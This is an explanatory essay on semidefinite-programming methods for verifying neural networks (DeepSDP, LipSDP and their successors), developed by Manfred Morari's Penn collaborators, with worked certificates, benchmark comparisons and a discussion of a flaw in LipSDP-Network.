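# Manfred Morari's influence on neural network verification through his Penn students and collaborators

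## Morari's collaborators at Penn and the method they took from control theory

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tested. From 2019, a small group at the University of Pennsylvania worked on this problem with tools from robust control, the branch of control theory that seeks guarantees for systems whose behavior is known only within bounds. One member, Manfred Morari, was already known for his work on model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer repeatedly optimizes a plan over a short horizon, applies the first action, and plans again.

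Morari, born in 1951, is a chemical engineer by training. According to L4DC's *Manfred Morari*, a conference biography, he was on the faculty of the University of Wisconsin from 1977 to 1983, then held a chair at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and headed the Automatic Control Laboratory at ETH Zurich from 1994 to 2008. Swiss universities retire professors at 65, but Morari wanted to keep working. Academic Tree's *Manfred Morari*, a crowd-sourced genealogy of researchers, lists him at Penn from 2016. He was still teaching and doing research there in April 2026, when Control Global's *Across an ocean and to the frontier of control theory* (2026) marked his election to the Process Automation Hall of Fame.

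That profile is also the best source for Morari's own view of his change of subject, though it contains little. He calls Penn "a perfect environment for me to move into a different area", meaning the combination of learning and control. Control Global also paraphrases his belief that the field has not yet figured out how to use AI effectively in engineering education. The profile includes a prediction that the meeting of AI and control theory will probably define the next era of research, but this may be the journalist's own view. Beyond this, Morari seems to have said little in public about learning in control, and nothing about AI safety. He and his co-authors do argue in the introductions to their papers that safety-critical systems need guarantees, but those statements are not his alone.

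### Who wrote what, and who supervised whom

Three methods make up the core of the Penn work. Mahyar Fazlyab, Morari and George Pappas (2019) introduced DeepSDP, which bounds what a network can output, in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. Fazlyab, Robey, Hamed Hassani, Morari and Pappas (2019) introduced LipSDP, which bounds how sensitive a network is to its input, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. In 2020, Haimin Hu, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas introduced Reach-SDP, for networks that control physical systems. Only Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas co-wrote all three papers, and Fazlyab was first author of two.

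Neural network verification is a small part of Morari's published work. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 134 journal articles and 204 conference papers by him as of mid-2025. Going by their titles, perhaps ten concern proofs about neural networks or the learning of stability proofs. Some of the others show how an MPC specialist might have come to want such proofs. In 2018 he and Pappas co-wrote a paper on approximating MPC with neural networks. MPC solves an optimization problem at every step, and a network trained to imitate the solutions can be much faster, but someone then has to show that it still respects the constraints. Victor Preciado, another Penn professor, and Shaoru Chen wrote several papers with Morari between 2020 and 2024, some on robust MPC and some on learning Lyapunov functions (energy-like functions that decrease along a system's trajectories and so prove stability).

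Fazlyab, Alexander Robey, Hu and Chen were all students at Penn, but the documents establish only that they were Morari's co-authors. Robey lists Hassani and Pappas as his doctoral advisers, from 2018 to 2024, and Chen lists Preciado, from 2017 to 2022. Preciado was very likely Fazlyab's adviser too, though the evidence is less direct. The University of Pennsylvania's thesis repository entry, *Fazlyab, Mahyar*, gives Preciado's name beside Fazlyab's without stating a role, and doesn't mention Morari. Hu took a master's degree at Penn in 2020 and, according to Princeton's Safe Robotics Lab, began his doctorate at Princeton that fall. His public biographies name no adviser for the master's. Morari could still have taught all four a great deal. Fazlyab, for example, was still at Penn in 2019, after his thesis, and the thesis record doesn't show who guided him then.

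Fazlyab had moved to Johns Hopkins University by the end of 2021 and still appears to be there. Hu finished his Princeton doctorate in 2025. His page on the website of xLAB, a Penn laboratory, lists him as a postdoctoral scholar there and an incoming assistant professor of computer science at Johns Hopkins. Chen spent a year and a half at Microsoft Research and since August 2024 has been a machine-learning engineer at LinkedIn, where he works on generative AI for advertising. Robey became a postdoctoral researcher under Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University and consulted for Gray Swan, an AI security company. His CV shows both positions running to May 2026 and lists none after them.

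In 2018, before the work on neural networks, Preciado, Fazlyab, Alejandro Ribeiro and Morari published *Analysis of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, which dblp lists under the SIAM Journal on Optimization. Fazlyab's thesis of the same year, *Control Theoretic Methods In Analysis And Design Of Optimization Algorithms*, belongs to the same line of work. It is about how fast an algorithm such as gradient descent approaches the minimum of a function, and how to prove the rate.

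The control theorist's trick is to see the algorithm as a feedback loop. Gradient descent updates its guess by the rule

x(k+1) = x(k) − h ∇g(x(k)),

where g is the function to minimize and h the step size. Everything in this rule is linear except the gradient ∇g. The analyst doesn't know which g a user will bring, only (say) that it is convex and that its curvature has a known ceiling. Those two facts already tie each change in the gradient to the change in x through a quadratic inequality. So the analyst throws the gradient away, keeps the inequality, and proves a convergence rate for every g that obeys it.

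The method extends easily to neural networks because the usual activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied at each neuron, are also gradients of convex functions. ReLU, max(0, x), is the derivative of ½ max(0, x)². Fazlyab and colleagues rely on this fact. A layer of neurons replaces the gradient as the nonlinear component of the loop, and the same kind of inequality describes both.

### Proving something about every input

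Verifying a neural network f means determining whether f(x) lies in a set S of acceptable outputs for every input x in a set X. In image classification, X might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and S the outputs in which the correct label keeps the highest score. It is often convenient to restate this as a maximization. Let J be a function that is positive exactly when the output is unacceptable, and let J* be the largest value of J(f(x)) over X. The network is safe if J* ≤ 0.

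If f were linear, and J and X simple enough, this would be a routine problem, but activation functions make it hard. A ReLU neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input, and the whole network is linear within any one pattern of ons and offs. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the function being maximized has many separate peaks. An ordinary search climbs one of them and stops. If that peak is above zero, the search has found an input that breaks the requirement, but a peak below zero doesn't prove that the requirement holds, because there may be a higher one elsewhere.

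Exact methods (also called complete methods) encode a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program or a logical formula. A solver then works through all the on-off patterns, discarding as many as it can without examining them, and returns either a proof or a counterexample. Running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In their 2021 tutorial, *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas don't expect these methods to scale to large problems, though they grant that small networks with small input sets can be within reach.

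The alternative is to solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is a guaranteed but possibly loose bound on the answer to the original one. Here the relaxation gives an upper bound J̄ on J*. The network is safe if J̄ ≤ 0, but if J̄ > 0, either the network is unsafe or the bound is too loose to prove it safe. Relaxations differ in how often they fail to verify a safe network and in how much computation they take. Linear programming takes the least computation of the common convex relaxations, but Fazlyab and colleagues note that its bounds become loose for large networks or large input sets. The Penn group accepted heavier computation to get tighter bounds.

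### Quadratic constraints, the S-procedure and semidefinite programs

Their relaxation has the same first move as the 2018 work. Remove each activation function and keep only some inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. A quadratic constraint is an inequality of this kind with nothing in it beyond squares, products, linear terms and constants. For a function φ it has the general form

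[x, φ(x), 1] Q [x, φ(x), 1]ᵀ ≥ 0 for all x,

where Q is a symmetric matrix. Suppose, for example, that the graph of φ always lies between the lines y = 0 and y = x. Then y and y − x never have the same sign, so y(y − x) ≤ 0. ReLU sits exactly on the edge of that region, which allows something sharper: y(y − x) = 0, together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The three conditions pin ReLU down completely. Tanh and the sigmoid don't lie on the edge of any such region, so their constraints are looser, but any chord drawn between two points on either curve has a slope between 0 and 1, and that too is a quadratic inequality.

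The input set gets the same treatment. For a single input between −1 and 1 the constraint is 1 − x² ≥ 0.

The real network's values satisfy the constraints, so anything that holds for every combination of numbers satisfying them must also hold for the network. Fazlyab and colleagues acknowledge that the idea comes from robust control, where engineers used it to describe components that were nonlinear, uncertain or changing over time. Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer gave it its general form in 1997, with constraints on whole signals integrated over time (hence "integral quadratic constraints"). For neural networks, the Penn group added the constant 1 to the vector so that the constraints could also express fixed limits, such as tanh never exceeding 1.

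What remains is to get from the constraints to the conclusion, and for this robust control has the S-procedure: proving one quadratic inequality from others by adding them up with suitable multipliers. Say the goal is to show that q₀ ≥ 0 whenever q₁ ≥ 0 and q₂ ≥ 0, where all three are quadratic expressions in the same variables. Look for numbers λ₁ ≥ 0 and λ₂ ≥ 0 such that

q₀ − λ₁q₁ − λ₂q₂ ≥ 0

for all values of the variables whatsoever. If they exist the goal follows at once, because wherever q₁ and q₂ are non-negative, q₀ is at least λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂, which is itself non-negative. (Where a constraint is an equality, its multiplier may have either sign.) The multipliers are a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence proves the property. With several constraints the converse can fail: q₀ ≥ 0 may be true although no multipliers prove it. This is a second source of looseness, on top of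 whatever the constraints themselves left out.

A computer can search for the multipliers. Every quadratic expression corresponds to a symmetric matrix, and the expression is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite. Since the matrix of q₀ − λ₁q₁ − λ₂q₂ depends linearly on λ₁ and λ₂, the search is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimization problem with a linear objective in which a matrix depending linearly on the unknowns must be positive semidefinite. Because the problem is convex, any local optimum is also a global one. Morari knew this kind of optimization long before he applied it to neural networks. In 1996 he, Mayuresh Kothare and Venkataramanan Balakrishnan published *Robust constrained model predictive control using linear matrix inequalities*, and linear matrix inequalities are the kind of constraint found in an SDP.

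### A certificate worked by hand

Take a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and an output that adds them:

f(x) = y₁ + y₂, where y₁ = ReLU(x), y₂ = ReLU(−x) and x lies in [−1, 1].

This sum equals the absolute value of x, so its true maximum is 1. The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. That bound is correct but twice the true maximum, because the method doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same x. y₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1, and y₂ only at x = −1.

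The quadratic constraints remember it. The two neurons satisfy

y₁(y₁ − x) = 0 and y₂(y₂ + x) = 0.

Write s = y₁ + y₂ for the output and d = y₁ − y₂ for the difference. Adding the two equalities and doubling the result gives

s² + d² − 2xd = 0.

Now consider the identity

2 − 2s = (1 − s)² + (x − d)² + (1 − x²).

To check it, we can expand the right-hand side to get 2 − 2s + (s² + d² − 2xd), where the expression in parentheses is zero. Before expansion, the first two terms on the right are squares, and the third is non-negative because x lies in [−1, 1]. So 2 − 2s is never negative, and s is at most 1.

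An identity like this looks like a lucky find, but an SDP solver would reach it by routine. Let b be the bound to prove, γ the multiplier on the input constraint and λ the multiplier on both ReLU equalities. The S-procedure requires that

b − s − γ(1 − x²) + (λ/2)(s² + d² − 2xd) ≥ 0

for all real x, s and d. The left-hand side splits into a part with only s in it and a part with only x and d. The s part is non-negative when b ≥ γ + 1/(2λ), and the other when γ ≥ λ/2. For a given positive λ, then, the best provable bound is

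b = λ/2 + 1/(2λ).

Setting λ to either 2 or ½ proves that the output never exceeds 1.25. That bound is valid but loose. The smallest bound is b = 1, which occurs at λ = 1 and γ = ½. These two multipliers are the certificate, and they give the identity above divided by two.

The proof didn't use y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, so it holds not only for ReLU but also for a function that jumps back and forth between 0 and x. This small example also doesn't show that SDPs beat linear programs. On this input range, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so a linear program would give the same bound with less computation. The semidefinite matrix here has four rows, one each for x, y₁, y₂ and the constant 1, and in the general method each additional neuron adds another row.

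## DeepSDP: bounding what a neural network can output

DeepSDP extends the worked example from two neurons to networks of any depth. Fazlyab and colleagues released it in March 2019 and published the journal version in 2022. The user supplies a set of inputs, a network and a requirement on the output. DeepSDP represents each as a symmetric matrix, and a solver looks for multipliers that combine the three matrices into a proof that the output meets the requirement.

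### One matrix inequality

The input set is usually a box, in which each input xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. Then (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0, since neither factor can be negative. DeepSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by some γᵢ ≥ 0 and adds them up, and P is the matrix of the sum. The solver chooses the γᵢ, so a box with ten inputs adds ten unknowns. An ellipsoid adds only one, while a polytope (a region with flat faces) can add one for every pair of faces.

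The activation functions contribute a matrix Q, built in the same way from the quadratic constraints of the previous section. Before the semidefinite program is solved, a quick interval calculation finds a range for the input to each neuron. If that input can't be negative, a ReLU neuron is always on, and the constraint y ≥ x tightens to y = x. The constraint's multiplier can then be positive or negative, which can improve the bound.

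A third matrix, S, describes the safe outputs through the condition

[x, f(x), 1] S [x, f(x), 1]ᵀ ≤ 0.

For example, to require that a single output never exceed d, one chooses S so that the left-hand side is a positive multiple of f(x) − d.

These matrices refer to different quantities, so they can't yet be added. DeepSDP rewrites all three in terms of one long vector z, which lists the network's inputs, the output of every neuron and the constant 1. The weights and biases make this possible, because whatever enters a neuron is a linear function of the layer before it. The condition to check is then

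M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where M_in, M_mid and M_out are the rewritten matrices and ⪯ 0 means that zᵀMz ≤ 0 for every vector z, M being their sum.

If the solver finds a P and a Q that satisfy this, the network meets the safety requirement for every input in the set. When z contains the values the network produces from such an input, the M_in term is non-negative because the input is in the set, and the M_mid term is non-negative because the activation functions obey their constraints. The three terms add up to at most zero, so the M_out term must be at most zero, as the safety requirement demands. In the absolute-value example, the terms are γ(1 − x²), −λ[y₁(y₁ − x) + y₂(y₂ + x)] and y₁ + y₂ − b. With γ = ½, λ = 1 and b = 1, their sum is never positive.

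If no such P and Q exist, the network may or may not meet the requirement. The matrix inequality has to hold for every vector z, including vectors that no input could produce, and it may fail for one of those. The failed search also doesn't yield an input that violates the requirement.

Users often want a bound without having a particular limit in mind. The solver can then treat d as another unknown and minimize it. Doing this in several directions encloses the possible outputs in a polytope, and solving a variant of the problem gives a small ellipsoid around them.

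### Coupling neurons that share an activation function

So far each neuron has had its own constraints, but most networks use the same activation function throughout. Write aᵢ for the number entering neuron i and yᵢ for its output. The points (aᵢ, yᵢ) and (aⱼ, yⱼ) then lie on the same curve, so the slope limits given earlier for tanh and the sigmoid, which ReLU also obeys, tie the two neurons together:

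(yⱼ − yᵢ)(yⱼ − yᵢ − (aⱼ − aᵢ)) ≤ 0.

The two neurons can be in different layers.

For ReLU, a little algebra shows what this adds. Let v = y − a, which is zero when the neuron is on and non-negative when it is off. For every neuron yv = 0, so the constraint reduces to

yᵢvⱼ + yⱼvᵢ ≥ 0.

This has to be stated explicitly, even though it follows from the four numbers being nonnegative, because the S-procedure only adds constraints together and never multiplies one by another. It can't derive yᵢvⱼ ≥ 0 from yᵢ ≥ 0 and vⱼ ≥ 0, so facts about products have to be added as separate constraints.

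A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own multiplier, so 100 neurons add 4,950 unknowns and 1,000 neurons add 499,500. Without the coupling, the number of unknowns for the activation functions grows only in proportion to n. Fazlyab and colleagues saw no benefit from coupling neurons within a layer, but coupling them across layers tightened the bounds considerably. Most pairs turned out to be redundant, but the researchers had no way to tell in advance which ones and left that as an open problem.

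### Results on random networks

The main comparison used random ReLU networks with ten inputs, one output and one to five hidden layers. Each input could vary by 0.2 around 1, and the task was to bound the largest possible output. Fazlyab and colleagues generated 100 networks of each depth and ran four methods on them: an exact mixed-integer solver, DeepSDP, an earlier SDP by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, and a linear program. The table gives the averages. Smaller bounds are better, and the linear program's running time was negligible.

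| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier SDP | Linear program | DeepSDP time (s) | Earlier SDP time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79.0 | 94.7 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 | 164.6 | 207.8 |

At five layers, the linear program's bound is almost 14 times DeepSDP's. DeepSDP's advantage over the earlier SDP is much smaller, negligible at one layer and about 18 percent at five.

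Nobody knows how close 218.8 is to the true maximum, because there are no exact answers beyond two layers, where the exact solver already needed 26 seconds. At two layers, DeepSDP's bound was 24 percent too high. The true maximum roughly doubled from one layer to two, while DeepSDP's bound more than quadrupled with each layer after that, so a large part of the 218.8 may well be overestimation.

These networks were also small and untrained, though the paper does include one trained network, which imitates a predictive controller. Fazlyab and colleagues name limited scalability as a drawback of SDPs in general, and their method covers only fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer.

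### The earlier SDP, and DeepSDP as a dual

The first SDP relaxation for neural network verification predates DeepSDP. In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) credit it to Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang in 2018. Fazlyab and colleagues call the 2018 relaxation the closest work to theirs, and they took from it the three conditions that define ReLU.

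Raghunathan and her co-authors used a technique called lifting. They put the network's inputs, all its neuron values and the constant 1 into a vector z, and formed the matrix Z = zzᵀ, whose entries are the products of every two entries of z. Any quadratic constraint on the neurons is linear in the entries of Z. The only difficult condition left is that Z equal zzᵀ for some vector z. The relaxation replaces this with the weaker condition that Z be positive semidefinite, which makes the problem an SDP.

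Lifting has products of neuron values as its unknowns, and DeepSDP has multipliers. The two are connected by duality: every SDP has a partner problem with one multiplier for each constraint of the original, and any feasible choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. Brown and colleagues class DeepSDP as a method on the dual side and translate it back into a problem about Z. For ReLU networks, most of the constraints turn out to be the same as in the 2018 relaxation. The earlier SDP also has upper limits on each neuron's value, while DeepSDP also has the constraints on products. (The translation makes yᵢvⱼ and yⱼvᵢ non-negative separately. That is slightly stronger than the original coupling constraint, which covers only their sum.)

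So for ReLU networks, the robust control approach produced a method closely related to an existing one. DeepSDP added coupling across layers, a wider choice of input sets and, most importantly, support for tanh, sigmoid and other activation functions besides ReLU.

Brown and colleagues also formulated an exact relaxation, which requires Z to be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of products zzᵀ in which no vector z has a negative entry. The resulting problem is convex, but even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. A practical substitute, called a doubly non-negative relaxation, requires Z to be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries.

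They tried this on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. It was often exact, and its median error was orders of magnitude below that of the other SDPs. DeepSDP was sometimes exact, but the 2018 relaxation never was. When they removed the requirement that entries be non-negative, the relative error rose to at least 243, which made the bounds useless. DeepSDP's coupling constraints partially impose that requirement, which helps explain why they were worth the extra computation. But these networks are tiny, and the experiment doesn't show how the ranking changes with size.

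### Making the SDPs smaller

An SDP with one matrix for the whole network soon becomes too large to solve. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) replaces that matrix with a smaller one for each pair of adjacent layers. This works because each layer depends directly only on the one before it, which gives the large matrix a chain-like (chordal) pattern. By a theorem about such matrices, the split loses no accuracy as long as the small matrices agree where they overlap.

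The 2018 SDP can give a looser bound than a plain linear program, even for a single neuron, because it lacks the straight line that bounds ReLU from above over a known input range. Batten and colleagues also added that line, so their bound is never looser than either method's.

Their tests used classifiers of handwritten digits and counted the share of 100 images for which the verifier could prove that no small perturbation changes a correct label. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, the new method verified 92 percent of the images, and the better of two strengthened linear programs verified 60.1 percent. An attack algorithm had shown that no verifier could exceed 96 percent. On a network with nine layers of 200, the new method verified 42 percent and the better linear program 52.8 percent. The new method was about 4.5 to 10.5 times faster than the 2018 SDP on the four deep networks,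 but it still took more than half an hour per image on the two larger ones.

Batten and colleagues built on the 2018 relaxation and cited DeepSDP only as related work. Anton Xue, Lars Lindemann and Rajeev Alur started from DeepSDP and used chordal sparsity to split its large matrix inequality into an equivalent set of smaller ones. Morari did not co-author any of these follow-up papers.

### Bound propagation and the verification competition

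The verifiers that now handle the largest networks take a different approach, called linear bound propagation. Suppose the number a entering a ReLU neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The neuron's output y then satisfies

αa ≤ y ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Both limits are straight lines. Substituting them backward from the output, layer by layer, gives a linear function of the network's inputs that bounds the output. Finding the maximum of a linear function over a box is trivial: set each input to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The work is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast, and the verifier can tune the values of α to tighten the result.

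If the bound is still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the problem in two, with an undecided neuron on in one half and off in the other. That neuron is linear in each half, so its relaxation is exact. The verifier bounds both halves and splits again where necessary, until it has proved the property on every piece or found a counterexample. In the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially, like the number of on-off patterns in an exact method, but a decent bound proves the property for many patterns at once.

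The best-known verifier of this kind, α,β-CROWN, won the latest annual competition. It scored 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400 in the main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 2,278.6, and PyRAT came third with 1,813.6. None of the developers of the 13 competing tools mention semidefinite programming in their descriptions. α,β-CROWN also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

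Branching seems to matter a great deal. An entry called SuperSimple used the same kind of tuned linear bounds as α,β-CROWN but without branching, and it proved 544 properties compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and α,β-CROWN has other refinements. Still, it suggests why the competition went the way it did. In the time an SDP takes to compute one tight bound, a GPU can compute a huge number of loose ones on ever smaller pieces of the problem.

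One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from a trial on six image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks and still ran out of time on 2,994 of them. For one network the failure rate was 14 percent. A tighter bound would help in such cases if it could be computed quickly enough.

### Hybrids

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gets some of the tightness of an SDP without running an SDP solver. The method is for ball-shaped input sets, which limit the Euclidean size of a perturbation. Ordinary bound propagation first encloses the ball in a box, so its bounds must also cover perturbations far larger than the limit. With n inputs, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the center as the surface of the ball, or about 55 times for a small color image with 3,072 values.

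Chiu and colleagues wrote the SDP relaxation for a single layer in Brown and colleagues' form and derived its dual by hand. This gives a formula for a linear bound that is valid on the ball itself. The formula adds one unknown per layer, the multiplier on the ball constraint, and fits into existing bound propagation software.

They tested SDP-CROWN on an image classifier with about 65,000 neurons, while conventional SDP methods become impractical above roughly 10,000. It verified 63.5 percent of the images, at 73 seconds each. Three versions of ordinary bound propagation, two of them with branching, verified between 2.5 and 6 percent. These are weak baselines here, since multiplying together a Lipschitz constant for each layer verified 47.5 percent in almost no time.

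Huan Zhang, who advises the α,β-CROWN team, co-wrote SDP-CROWN, but the team's 2026 competition entry doesn't list it among its core techniques. Most of the competition's robustness benchmarks use boxes, where SDP-CROWN's main advantage doesn't apply. DeepSDP's influence on SDP-CROWN is also indirect. Chiu and colleagues cite DeepSDP as one of several SDP methods and credit it with extending such methods to general activation functions.

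Other researchers are still trying to reduce the computation needed to solve the full SDP. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) replaced the large matrix Z in the doubly non-negative relaxation with the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose. This cuts the number of unknowns from about n² to 2n but makes the problem non-convex. A solver can stop at a local optimum, which isn't a valid bound, so a second step searches for multipliers that prove the optimum is global. In tests on 100 ReLU networks, the method matched the exact answer 95 percent of the time. Its running time grew linearly with network size, while a standard solver's grew cubically. The method currently works only on ReLU networks, so it lacks the generality that was DeepSDP's clearest advantage over the 2018 relaxation.

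## LipSDP: bounding how sensitive a network is to its input

DeepSDP has to solve a new semidefinite program for every set of inputs. LipSDP, which the Penn group released three months later, in June 2019, solves one for the whole network. The answer is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. If L is such a bound for a network f, then

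‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length.

### From sensitivity to a guaranteed label

A classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest. Suppose that for some image the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin m. A perturbation that changes the label has to close this gap, and the shortest way to do so is to lower the winner and raise the runner-up by m/2 each, which moves the vector of scores a distance of m/√2. A perturbation of size ε moves the scores by at most Lε. The label therefore can't change as long as

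ε < m/(√2·L).

With a margin of 5 and L = 10, for instance, no perturbation smaller than about 0.35 can change the label. If a better method lowers L to 5, the guaranteed radius doubles for the same network.

Once L is known, checking an image takes a single run of the network. But L has to cover the steepest point in the whole input space, and that point may be far from any real image. A calculation restricted to the neighborhood of one image, like DeepSDP's, can prove more about that image.

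Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. The usual shortcut is to multiply the norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the most it can stretch a vector. This gives a valid upper bound because ReLU and tanh never enlarge the difference between two inputs. But the bound is exact only if the vector each layer stretches most comes out pointing in the direction the next layer stretches most, and the error compounds in a deep network.

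### How LipSDP computes the bound

LipSDP compares two runs of the same network, on inputs x and x′, and keeps track only of the differences. Write Δaᵢ for the change in the number entering neuron i and Δyᵢ for the change in its output. The slope limits on the activation function mean that Δyᵢ never has the opposite sign to Δaᵢ and is never larger, so

Δyᵢ(Δaᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint on changes instead of values. The biases cancel out of it. Fazlyab and colleagues give each constraint a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and look for the smallest ρ such that

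ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − 2 Σ λᵢ Δyᵢ(Δaᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0

for all values of Δx and the Δyᵢ. By the S-procedure, √ρ is then a bound on the Lipschitz constant.

A network with two neurons, which Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, constructed for a purpose explained below, is small enough to work by hand:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

When x changes by δ, so does the input to each neuron. Call the resulting changes in the two tanh values u₁ and u₂. Then

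δ² − (u₁ − u₂)² = (δ − u₁ − u₂)² + 2u₁(δ − u₁) + 2u₂(δ − u₂).

The first term on the right is a square, and the other two are non-negative by the slope constraint. So the output, which changes by u₁ − u₂, never changes by more than the input does, and L = 1 is a valid bound. Both multipliers equal 1, and no other choice gives a smaller bound. The steepest slope of f is about 0.93, near x = ±1. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices gives a looser bound, √2 · √2 = 2.

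Fazlyab and colleagues offered three variants, which differ in the number of multipliers:

- LipSDP-Neuron has one for each neuron, as above.
- LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, which makes it faster and looser. It is still never looser than the product of norms, because that product corresponds to one particular choice of layer multipliers, as Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out.
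- LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of neurons, in imitation of DeepSDP's coupling. Fazlyab and colleagues presented it as the most accurate of the three, but its bounds can be false.

### Results in 2019

The main comparison used networks with five hidden layers, trained to recognize MNIST's handwritten digits with over 97 percent accuracy. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than both rival methods. One of these, by Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet, takes exponentially longer as layers are added. The other, by Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman, uses a greedy search that can underestimate the Lipschitz constant, so its result isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound.

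Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that their bounds almost equaled the true constants, because the bounds were close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which the paper calls a lower bound. This inference isn't safe, because the true constant can be smaller than that norm. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its constant is 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. The norm is the Lipschitz constant the network would have if every activation function were replaced by the identity, y = a. Since the identity satisfies the same slope constraints, LipSDP can never give a smaller bound than this norm. The MNIST result therefore shows that the bounds were close to the smallest LipSDP could give for those networks, but not how close they were to the true constants.

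In a second experiment, Fazlyab and colleagues examined networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to cause a mistake. Two such training methods, one based on linear programming and one on simulated attacks, produced networks with clearly lower Lipschitz bounds than standard training did. As they made the robust training stricter, both accuracy and the Lipschitz constant fell.

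Fazlyab and colleagues split a network with 50,000 hidden neurons (500 layers of 100) into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the results. This took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and about 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. LipSDP-Neuron also took about 12 minutes on a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, which can't be split this way. Splitting makes the bound somewhat less accurate, since multiplying the results doesn't account for how neighboring pieces fit together. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, objected that any method of bounding Lipschitz constants can use the same trick, and called the test networks "still relatively simple".

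For sigmoid networks, the 2019 bounds are much looser than necessary. The sigmoid's maximum slope is ¼, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) confirm in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, but Fazlyab and colleagues used 1. Each hidden layer of sigmoids therefore makes the bound four times higher than it has to be. The bound is still valid, and users can set the slope limits themselves in the published code.

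### The error in the Network variant

Pauli and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart, showed in 2020 that LipSDP-Network is wrong. For every pair of neurons, this variant assumes that

(Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)[(Δaᵢ − Δaⱼ) − (Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)] ≥ 0.

In the tanh network both neurons receive the same change δ, so Δa₁ − Δa₂ = 0 and the assumption becomes −(u₁ − u₂)² ≥ 0. This holds only if u₁ = u₂, which would mean the output never changes, so LipSDP-Network accepts any bound above 0. But f(x) rises from 0.46 to 1.02 as x goes from −1 to 0, so bounds near 0 are wrong.

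DeepSDP's coupling is valid because it compares two points on the same activation curve, whereas LipSDP-Network compares two changes, and the size of a change depends on where it starts on the curve. When the input moves from −1 to 0, the first neuron's input goes from 0 to 1, where tanh is steep, and its output rises by 0.76. The second neuron's input goes from −2 to −1, where tanh is flatter, and its output rises by 0.20.

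In the original proof, Fazlyab and colleagues shift each neuron's curve so that its starting point lies at the origin. They then mistakenly apply a lemma for neurons that all share one curve, but the shifted curves differ unless the neurons started at the same point.

Pauli and colleagues also tested the assumption directly on two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 while its output stays at 0. The second neuron's input and output both rise from 0 to 1. They evaluated an expression equal to twice the left-hand side of the inequality above and reported −2. The correct value is −3, but any negative number disproves the assumption.

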